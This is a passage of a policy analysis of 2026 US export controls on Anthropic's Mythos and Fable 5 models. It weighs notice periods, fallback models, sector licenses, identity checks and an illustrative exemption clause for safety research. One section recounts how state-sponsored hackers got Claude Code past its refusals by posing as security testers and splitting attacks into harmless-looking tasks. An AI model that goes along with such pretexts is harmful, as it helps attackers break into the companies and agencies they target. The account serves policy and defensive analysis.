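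Few foreign organizations can have depended on the most powerful models by June, because few had access to them. iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model* reported that British banks were still waiting for access six weeks after Mythos first drew concern, and that Bailey thought the US administration's process was partly responsible. B2B News' *The kill switch is real* cites a report by the broadcaster RNZ that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre had special access to Mythos.

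The British government apparently had no good estimate of the country's dependence either. Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026) cites an August Financial Times report that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of how losing access to frontier models would affect British consumers and businesses.

An older model would do for a lot of everyday work. Three days after the June order, BankInfoSecurity's *Mythos Shutdown Contains a Message* (2026) reported that security experts had been trying to tell industrial operators they didn't need Mythos. Victor Wieczorek of the security firm GuidePoint said his team used language models to remove "drudgery," such as writing and reviewing reports of several hundred pages.

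Basic precautions still stop many attacks. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), which summarizes the paper *Sovereign by necessity?*, notes that the documented campaigns exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and services left open to the internet. A water company can fix all of these without a frontier model.

The newest models matter most for finding unknown flaws in large programs. According to Bailey's letter, Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software by May 22. Fable 5 was evidently weaker at this. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that nobody could give it the entire Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and ask for all the security bugs. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) also reports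 that he thought only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn small demonstrations of a flaw into fully autonomous attacks.

A hospital can benefit from such a model without having access to it. If a software company uses Mythos to find a flaw in its product and then repairs the flaw, customers abroad can install the update too. For cyber defense, access therefore matters most for the people who maintain widely used software, including those outside the United States.

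### Eighteen days without Fable 5

British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built Fable 5 into their work and lost access to it without warning on June 12, according to The Next Web. Anthropic had released the model only three days earlier, so they can't have relied on it for long. Anthropic left all its other models running, so most users, American or foreign, could presumably return to whatever they had used the week before.

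Some automated systems didn't switch back to an older model. In SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*, Mayur Upadhyaya, who runs the technology company APIContext, describes a conversation with the UK manager of a large cloud provider about the many organizations that had set their software to use Anthropic's latest model by default. When that model became unavailable, the work stopped and nothing alerted the staff. The account is second-hand and names no organization, but it's plausible, and falling back on an older model could often have prevented the failure.

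The best-known protest was an open letter from cybersecurity leaders, which Stamos organized on June 14. The signers asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to lift the order. AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic AI* (2026) reported more than 100 signatures, and by June 16 there were nearly 150. The signers argued that programmers and security teams need AI to fix new and old code faster than adversaries can attack it. They also asked for public rule-making and for transparent enforcement with "appropriate time given to remediate," according to Defense One (2026).

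Cyber defenders mainly feared what American companies would do next. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Stamos called the order a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research." Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, believed that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. She seems to have been at least partly right. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* predicted that the new safeguards would make Fable 5 even harder to use for defense, so some of the harm to defenders outlasted the shutdown.

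In SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, Edgard Capdevielle, head of the security company Nozomi Networks, argued more broadly that policy binds defenders but not attackers, who probably already have models almost as powerful. That is a good reason to give defenders strong tools. But as the open letter pointed out, other models could do what had alarmed officials, so defenders could use those while Fable 5 was unavailable. The letter is therefore a better argument against the order's reasoning than for the claim that the order did serious damage.

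There is little evidence of serious harm. None of these accounts describes an injured patient, a failed payment or a break-in that Fable 5 would have stopped. Bailey's letter, written nine days after the controls ended, reports no disruption from them, though he kept information about individual firms confidential. A break-in caused by a flaw that a defender missed in June might also come to light much later.

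June was an easy test because the models were new and the older ones remained available. A hospital would have much more trouble if an order removed a model it had used for a year, along with every earlier version.

Delaying a new model is less disruptive than withdrawing an existing one. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about twenty partners on June 26 and released it to everyone on July 9, according to *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (informationmatters, 2026). Defenders outside the group had to wait, but so did most Americans, and no hospital lost a tool it was already using.

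### What Huawei's customers got

When BIS put Huawei on the Entity List on May 16, 2019, some rural American carriers ran their networks on its equipment, and people around the world owned its phones. Four days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2019) permitted four activities for 90 days:

| Permitted activity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Maintaining networks and equipment, including software updates | Already fully operational, under a contract signed by May 16, 2019 |
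| Supporting phones, including software updates | Models available to the public by May 16, 2019 |
| Telling Huawei about security flaws in its products | Part of research critical to keeping existing networks and equipment reliable |
| Developing 5G standards | In a recognized international standards body |

Exporters did not have to apply; they wrote a statement explaining how the transaction qualified and kept it on file. The license only restored the rules from before the listing, so an item that had already needed a license for China still needed one.

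BIS seems to have written the license in a hurry. Its introduction gives the end date as August 14 in one place and August 19 in others. The introduction also covers reports of flaws that affect phones, but the binding text covers only networks and equipment, so a cautious lawyer could have told a researcher not to report a flaw in a Huawei phone.

Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the license would give operators "time to make other arrangements" and his department time to decide what to do in the long term. Lerude, an editor at Microwave Journal, noted that it gave American component suppliers no relief, except perhaps for repairs. The license protected people who already relied on Huawei's products without letting the company do business as before.

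BIS renewed the 90-day license five times, for between six weeks and three months each time, and it expired on August 13, 2020. The first renewal dropped the permission for standards work. When the license ended, BIS kept a narrow permission, with no end date, for security research and the disclosure of flaws in existing networks.

Google used the license to keep updating existing Huawei phones, while new models came without Google's apps. Carriers needed years to replace their network equipment, but the license's first deadline gave them only three months. In December 2020, four months after the license expired, Congress set aside $1.9 billion to help small American carriers remove Chinese equipment.

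Sanctions agencies more often issue wind-down licenses, which give people time to finish their business and leave. In 2026, OFAC gave users of its suspended Iran licenses 15 days. When it sanctioned the Russian aluminum company Rusal in April 2018, it first allowed about two months. Aluminum prices jumped, and within weeks OFAC issued a license that let customers maintain existing contracts until October instead of only winding them down. It extended that license several times and lifted the sanctions in January 2019, so customers that had kept buying never had to stop.

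A hospital that has no substitute for a service needs permission to maintain it more than time to stop using it. The timing of that permission matters even more. Huawei's network equipment kept running during the four days before the license was issued, but a model that runs on the developer's servers stops as soon as the developer turns it off. A comparable exemption for AI would therefore have to be in the original order.

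### Notice and continued service

One option is a notice period. Two weeks' notice instead of 90 minutes would have let Anthropic warn its customers in June, and a hospital could have tested another model before losing access to the one it used.

If the danger is urgent, though, an attacker also keeps access for those two weeks. The University of Surrey cites a finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that the best public models could complete more than half the steps of a simulated attack on a company network for about £65 per attempt. At that price, an attacker could make 1,000 attempts for £65,000, and the notice would give them a reason to hurry. The government could reduce the risk by having the developer block hacking requests immediately and letting other uses continue for two weeks. That works only if the developer's filters are reliable, which the government doubted in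 June.

Another option, suggested by the Huawei license, is to keep serving existing users for existing purposes. A cut-off date would stop an intelligence agency from gaining access through a front company set up after the order. It wouldn't stop an agency that had already opened accounts through a friendly bank or hospital, and an agency could open such accounts after every major release.

Limiting customers based on their past use would make it harder for a hidden user to copy the model's abilities on a large scale, since a clinic that had sent 500 prompts a day couldn't start sending 500,000. But a user might need only a few prompts to build a working hacking tool. If the danger comes from a broken safeguard, continued service leaves every existing customer able to exploit it. Continued service also has little benefit when a model is three days old, because hardly anyone depends on it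 yet. It makes more sense for a well-established model, or for repairs to chips that a hospital already owns.

### Falling back to an older model

An order could instead require the developer to turn off the dangerous model but explicitly allow it to move its customers to an earlier one. According to BankInfoSecurity, Fable 5's safeguards already sent certain kinds of requests to less capable models, so Anthropic could perhaps have sent all requests to them.

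The security risk is small even in an emergency. The dangerous model shuts off immediately, and a military user using a hospital as cover gets only a model that was already available. The hospital's work might become slower or less accurate, but its software wouldn't stop without warning.

The hospital would have to prepare for this, because an older model may format its answers differently or make mistakes the staff don't expect. Someone has to test it on the hospital's own tasks and repeat the test from time to time. Bailey describes a similar "stand-in facility" for banks, which would provide a minimum level of service after a serious disruption. Preparation would also help if a developer went bankrupt or had a technical failure.

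The order would have to name the permitted fallback clearly, since the June letter left it uncertain whether Mythos Preview was covered. A second American model would not help if the next order covered both. An open model on the hospital's own computers would be safer, but many of the strongest are Chinese. The University of Surrey notes that the United States has reportedly considered restricting its own use of Chinese open models. If allies had to adopt the same restriction, Washington would control access to both the main model and the fallback.

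Falling back to an older model is least useful for cyber defense, because a team that searches for flaws with last year's model may miss those an attacker finds with a newer one.

### Licenses by sector

The government could keep the newest model available to defenders through a sector-wide license. Members of Congress asked for something like this before the June order, requesting more "controlled defensive access to these tools for trusted defenders" in a May 13 letter to the national cyber director (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026). The list of approved organizations that followed in June included infrastructure providers, but only American ones.

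A published license would also make access less dependent on one company's judgment. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* observes that Anthropic was in effect deciding case by case which security teams kept Mythos Preview. With a sector license, a foreign power company could check the conditions to see whether it qualified.

However, the line between civilian and military use within a sector is not always clear. Some hospitals belong to armies, and a commercial bank may handle a defense ministry's payments. Even an ordinary hospital could share its password with an intelligence service, and if the license covers every hospital in a country, officials may never know which ones have done so.

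Monitoring would catch some of this misuse. A hospital has no obvious reason to ask for hacking tools, so a developer could block such requests without interfering with patient care. A bank's security team does have a reason, and its work may look the same as an attack. Sector licenses are therefore harder to police for security teams, which most need the newest model, than for hospitals, where an older one would usually be enough. Cyber defenders would probably need to be vetted individually and monitored by the developer.

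Officials wouldn't have time to write the license during an emergency, so they would need one ready, with a provision that lets them suspend particular functions, such as writing attack code. In the meantime, every licensed user would remain a possible source of leaks. The developer might still refuse to serve foreign hospitals if checking them cost too much, as some companies refused to sell medicine to Iran even though sanctions exempted it.

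### Guarantees between governments

The University of Surrey recommends that Britain negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. A company can promise less than a government can. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Microsoft has pledged to go to court if any government orders it to suspend services in Europe. But a court case could easily last longer than a hospital can wait, and the June controls ended before any judge had ruled on them.

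An agreement with an allied government could include a minimum notice period and a fallback model. The ally could vouch for its own hospitals and utilities, and inspect them. British officials, for example, are better placed than American ones to find out who actually uses a Leeds hospital's account. Vouching is less reassuring if the government might want to use the hospital as cover, so the United States would probably offer these terms only to close allies, and hospitals in most other countries would not benefit.

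Emergencies are the hardest part to negotiate. Washington would want the right to cut off access immediately if it saw an urgent danger. It described the June problem as one, so an agreement with that exception might not have helped Britain then. But without the exception, the United States would have to leave a dangerous model running abroad while it consulted its allies. A workable compromise might let Washington turn off the newest model at once but require it to keep an older one available.

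British politicians have become skeptical of such promises. According to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, a parliamentary committee concluded in July that Britain couldn't rely on its allies for access to technology. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, warned that the country risked being cut off "at the whim of its partners."

The United States has its own reason to guarantee access, because countries that fear losing it may choose other suppliers. The University of Surrey compares frontier AI to satellite navigation, where the possibility that Washington might deny the GPS signal helped persuade Europe to pay for Galileo and China to build BeiDou. Most countries cannot afford to build a frontier model, but they can choose Chinese open models, which the US government cannot switch off once a hospital has downloaded them.

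## Drafting an exemption that resists misuse

An exemption for hospitals or safety laboratories gives other people a reason to pose as one. To apply the exemption, a developer has to judge, often with little evidence, who is really using an account, whether they are doing the work they described, and whether they are passing their access to someone else.

### What a provider knows about its users

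A company that runs a model knows each account's email address, the payment card and roughly where the internet connection comes from. An Indian engineer living in Seattle on a work visa has a local address, an American bank card and a Seattle connection, so she looks the same to the company as her American neighbor. A user in Shanghai can look much the same with a borrowed card and a virtual private network.

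Under an order like the one in June 2026, the company would need to know her citizenship or residence status. After that order, Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls for assessing users' nationality.

The large developers already check some users' identities. OpenAI occasionally asks for a government ID to confirm that someone is eligible, and makes no exceptions, according to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* To verify their identity with Anthropic, individuals photograph a government ID and may also have to take a live selfie, according to *Identity verification on Claude*. Anthropic accepts driver's licenses as well as passports, but US licenses usually don't show citizenship. Even a passport can mislead, because a US permanent resident carries a foreign one but isn't a foreign person under export law,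 and someone with two nationalities can choose which passport to show.

The legal name, address and registration number that an organization gives Anthropic help confirm that it exists, but they don't show who owns it. This matters because BIS's November chip rule depends on where a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered.

The checks also reject honest people. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five commercial systems on 3,991 people, who photographed their IDs and faces with their own phones. Four systems wrongly rejected between 10.5 and 15.8 percent of users, and the fifth rejected 53.1 percent. One system rejected Black participants and people with darker skin at unusually high rates. Anthropic's users can retake a blurry photo, but the study's participants couldn't, because they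 didn't learn whether they had failed. Fewer people would probably be shut out for good in practice.

ID document checks also let some forgeries through. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security tested seven systems that check ID documents, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. The system that rejected the fewest genuine documents, 0.6 percent, accepted 13.8 percent of the fakes. If each fake independently had that chance of being accepted, a forger who submitted ten would get at least one through 77 percent of the time. Another system rejected more than 97 percent of genuine documents and still accepted over 10 percent of the fakes. The genuine IDs came from Maryland and California, so the test is weak evidence about foreign passports.

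Identity checks can also damage users' goodwill toward a company. In June, Anthropic updated its privacy policy to require ID "in certain circumstances," which outraged some users. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* described the checks as unlikely to help bring the model back.

Most of these problems shrink if an exemption depends on the institution instead of the individual. A university already keeps records of its students and staff, so a developer could check one university instead of 400 people.

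### The attackers who posed as defenders

In September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its coding tool, Claude Code, against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers broke into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

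Anthropic had trained the model to refuse such work. The hackers got around this by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be running defensive tests. Their software also divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or trying a password, that looked harmless on their own. The model did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, though it sometimes reported passwords that failed.

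The hackers only had to convince a model that they were security testers. Anthropic doesn't describe anyone asking the supposed security firms for a contract or calling the companies they claimed to be testing. An exemption for security testers could require both checks. The target could then expose a forged contract fairly easily by replying that it had hired nobody, though honest testers would also have to wait for the target's reply.

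*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, argues that no export restriction could have prevented the deception, because an attacker's prompt looks the same as a defender's. Single prompts often do look the same, but Anthropic detected the campaign from its sustained activity, which peaked at several requests per second. It then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. Monitoring therefore limited the campaign, but only after some break-ins had succeeded.

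Speed alone is a poor sign of misuse, since AISI also sends models thousands of automated prompts. A better sign is that the model is working on computers whose owners haven't agreed to a test. The developer may be able to see which computers the model is working on, but it has to ask someone whether the owners agreed.

### How approved access reaches someone else

A user can pass every check honestly and then give someone else access. A researcher might sell her password, for example. The developer would still see an approved account, perhaps active at odd hours or from a new city. The developer could make sharing harder by giving each person a separate login tied to a physical security key, but a buyer could still pay the researcher to type in the questions.

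Limits on each account do little to stop someone from copying a model through its answers. The three Chinese laboratories that Anthropic accused of this allegedly averaged about 670 exchanges per fraudulent account. The imaginary Beijing team would have 20,000 conversations, about 30 times as many. A limit of 1,000 exchanges per account would stop the team but might miss most of the copying. To catch the copiers, a developer has to look for signs of coordination between accounts, such as a shared payment method or similar questions.

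Stolen weights are the worst case, because a thief can run the model without an account and nobody can turn it off. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers likewise lose control of weights they publish. Each institution that holds a copy is another place to steal one. If 50 institutions had copies and each had a 1 percent chance of a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 40 percent. Giving institutions remote access instead of copies avoids this risk.

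### What each safeguard costs

| Condition | Misuse it limits | Cost to an honest laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Approved institutions | False identities and front companies | Paperwork, a wait, and disclosure of owners and funders |
| Logging | Resale, copying and false purposes | The developer can read confidential data and unpublished tests |
| Usage limits | Copying | Too few runs to find rare failures |
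| Secure premises | Theft of weights | Guarded rooms, extra staff or travel |
| Audits and reports | Misuse that other checks missed | Staff time, and a possible violation for each late report |

BIS has already used versions of these conditions for chips. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, data centers could apply for approved status if they met requirements on ownership, staff, suppliers and cybersecurity. BIS's *Advanced Compute Resources* lists FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data, among the requirements. A large cloud company can spread the cost of compliance over thousands of customers, but a safety laboratory with eight staff can't.

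In January 2026, BIS set conditions for licenses to send certain AI chips to China. Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what US customers receive (Federal Register, 2026), which a chipmaker can check against its own sales records. The buyer must also screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. If the buyer rents out the chips, it can't let anyone transfer weights trained on them to users not named on the license unless BIS agrees, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. That condition is much harder to meet because the buyer has to know what its customers do with their models.

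A usage limit is easy to administer if a developer only has to count its own traffic. The AI Diffusion Rule's limit on small chip orders applied to each recipient's yearly total, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* explains. A seller therefore also had to consider what the recipient had bought elsewhere. A similar limit on research access would require Anthropic to know how much a laboratory used OpenAI's models.

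Developers already lose some business because of logging. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and acknowledged that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers." If BIS applied its usual five-year recordkeeping rule to prompts, a hospital might refuse to send any patient data. A developer could instead keep the full text briefly and retain only the times, volumes and security alerts for longer.

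Logs can also make a developer more cautious, because a company that has stored suspicious prompts can't easily claim ignorance. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* warned cloud companies about helping customers from many countries train controlled models. It described a "substantial risk" that the customer would export the weights, in which case the cloud company could have aided a violation. A cautious company could have avoided that risk by refusing all such customers.

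Every extra condition also creates another way to break the rules. A laboratory that meets each of 20 conditions 99 percent of the time has an 18 percent chance of missing at least one. Under an ordinary license exception, a missed condition can turn permitted access into an unlicensed export, for which the developer may be strictly liable.

Even without a penalty, the cost of meeting the exemption's conditions can make a developer refuse to help a laboratory. Suppose the developer values the laboratory's research at $10,000 a year and spends $3,000 checking the laboratory. If log reviews, an audit and reports cost another $8,000, the developer loses $1,000 by helping. The conditions would then cause the same overcompliance the exemption was meant to prevent.

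### An illustrative clause

The clause below is an illustration. It isn't law, and no government or organization has proposed it. It assumes that BIS has again required a license for foreign access to a model.

> **License Exception for Safety Research (illustration only).** (a) *Who.* A developer may let any institution on BIS's public list for this exception use a controlled model, along with everyone who works or studies there, whatever their nationality. BIS must list an institution that names its owners and funders, has published safety research for at least a year, and does no work for a military, intelligence or security agency of a country under a US arms embargo. BIS must decide each application within 30 days. (b) *What.* The exception covers remote access to test a model or its safeguards. Users may turn off safeguards only if their institution's listing permits it. They may not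 obtain the weights or train another model on the answers. Neither BIS nor the developer may require approval of findings before publication, but the developer may check for accidental disclosure of its secrets. (c) *Conditions.* The institution gives each user a separate login, agrees on a usage limit with the developer, and reports misuse within three days of learning of it. The developer keeps full logs for 30 days and security alerts for one year. (d) *Safe harbor.* BIS may not penalize a developer for a user's breach if the developer checked the list, kept the logs, reviewed alerts within three days, and ended access within one day of confirming misuse. A later change to this clause does not remove protection for earlier access. (e) *Notice.* BIS must give 60 days' notice, with written reasons, before it removes an institution or ends this exception. In an emergency it may suspend access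 at once for up to 14 days, but must allow access to an earlier model. (f) *Appeal.* An institution may appeal a refusal, removal, suspension or missed deadline to an official who took no part in the decision. The official must rule within 20 days, and the institution may then go to court. (g) *Review.* BIS must publish the number of listings, refusals and breaches each year and review this clause every three years. The exception does not expire.

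Part (a) applies its test to institutions because developers can rarely establish a user's nationality. It covers "everyone who works or studies there" so that it includes doctoral students and visitors, whom the June list of American organizations may have left out. Unlike that list, it sets out what a laboratory has to show. BIS would also approve each institution once instead of reviewing every new model. However, requiring a year's publications would exclude new laboratories, including some with excellent staff.

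Part (b) limits the kind of access because safety research is hard to define. The ban on training another model targets copying, but it would also stop the Beijing team from using its deception tests to train a more honest model. The sentence on publication is meant to keep the team's results within the exclusion for fundamental research.

The conditions in (c) are few and do not require secure premises, since nobody outside the developer would hold the weights. A clause that covered copies of the weights would need to require secure premises.

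The safe harbor in (d) depends on steps a developer can confirm it has taken. It gives the developer three days to review an alert, so the existence of a log doesn't immediately make the developer liable. A developer that confirms misuse and keeps serving the user gets no protection. The clause wouldn't bind OFAC, so a developer would still have to check whether the institution or user was on a sanctions list.

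A chipmaking rule from January 2025 is a partial precedent. BIS added due diligence procedures for advanced chips because companies had asked for them. Factories had to presume that certain chips were restricted data center chips, but could overcome the presumption in specified ways. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS narrowed these options in November 2026. Regulators can narrow a safe harbor in the same way, so the clause protects access that a developer gave before any change.

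The 60 days in (e) would give a laboratory time to finish many experiments. BIS would need the emergency power for urgent dangers but might use it too freely, so after 14 days it would have to restore access or start the ordinary process.

Part (f) takes appeals away from the Under Secretary, who may have been involved in the original decision. Only Congress could create a full right to go to court, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from the statute under which judges usually review federal agencies.

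A review date often serves as an end date too. Part (g) separates them because temporary permissions attract few users.

### Three applicants

AISI would qualify. It has published research for years, and the British government owns and funds it. Some of its work draws on British security agencies, which would disqualify it if (a) excluded every institution that worked with a security agency, but the United Kingdom isn't under a US arms embargo. BIS could allow AISI to test models with the safeguards off, but not to hold the weights. Like any license exception, the clause would not have affected the White House's informal request in September.

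The Beijing university would qualify only if none of its departments worked for China's military or security agencies. One engineering professor's missile contract would disqualify the whole university, including the deception team. BIS could list the team's laboratory separately, but someone would then have to keep the professor's group from using its logins. Even a listed university might not find a supplier, because developers have their own rules on China.

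Suppose a Chinese intelligence agency sets up a small safety company in Singapore. It pays a local businessman to pose as the owner and uses AI to write a year's worth of plausible papers. BIS might discover this by tracing the money. But even if BIS had an 80 percent chance of catching each such company, an agency that set up five would still have a 67 percent chance of getting at least one onto the list.

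That company would get remote access with the safeguards on, but it couldn't take the weights. Any new jailbreak it found would appear in logs the developer could see, but someone would have to recognize it. If the company started attacking real computers, the developer might notice the pattern, as Anthropic did in 2025, though perhaps only after the first break-ins. The clause can't stop everyone who poses as a researcher, but it makes doing so slower and more expensive than typing a false story into a chatbot.

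### How published proposals compare

In a letter published by Senator Wyden's office (2026), a bipartisan group of three senators and three House members asked BIS to create a "trusted countries list" of nations that respect human rights and don't spy on the United States. Americans would need a license to do business with intelligence or security agencies in any other country. The letter isn't about AI research, but BIS could use such a list in (a) instead of the arms embargoes. That would be stricter, because many countries under no embargo wouldn't qualify. It could also exclude some allies, since friendly governments sometimes spy on each other.

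The lawmakers also want foreign surveillance companies to swear that they have no intelligence or security clients outside the trusted countries. A sworn statement from a laboratory would give a developer a document to rely on and expose an honest laboratory's staff to prosecution if they were careless. It wouldn't deter a foreign spy who never planned to enter the United States.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set by statute and "grounded in technical facts." It has begun drafting a way to score jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Anthropic proposes scoring a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it.

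BIS could use such a score to decide when the emergency power in (e) applies. The June jailbreak would have scored low on added ability if Anthropic's comparison with other models was right. But the companies would be helping to write the test for restricting their own products, so the government would need its own testers to check the scores.

Other proposals are based on free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, doubts that they generally are, because weights mainly serve as instructions for a machine. If Rozenshtein is right, the Constitution may not require these protections, but Congress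 could still write them into law.

American courts have developed such protections for systems that license speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, to bear the burden of proof, and to leave the final decision to a judge. The illustrative clause has deadlines, but the institution must start the appeal. A version closer to *Freedman* would make BIS persuade a judge before extending a 14-day suspension. BIS would probably object that its evidence was secret, but federal judges can examine classified evidence in private.

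Noble and McSherry (2026) worry more about the government's motives. In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, they call the administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst. The written reasons in (e) would help with this concern, because a judge could compare them with the evidence and with how BIS treated other developers.

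None of these procedures works if the restriction itself is secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the administration still hadn't published its framework for AI models. It was unclear which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments. A developer that doesn't know whether it needs permission to work with AISI can't tell whether an exemption would provide it.
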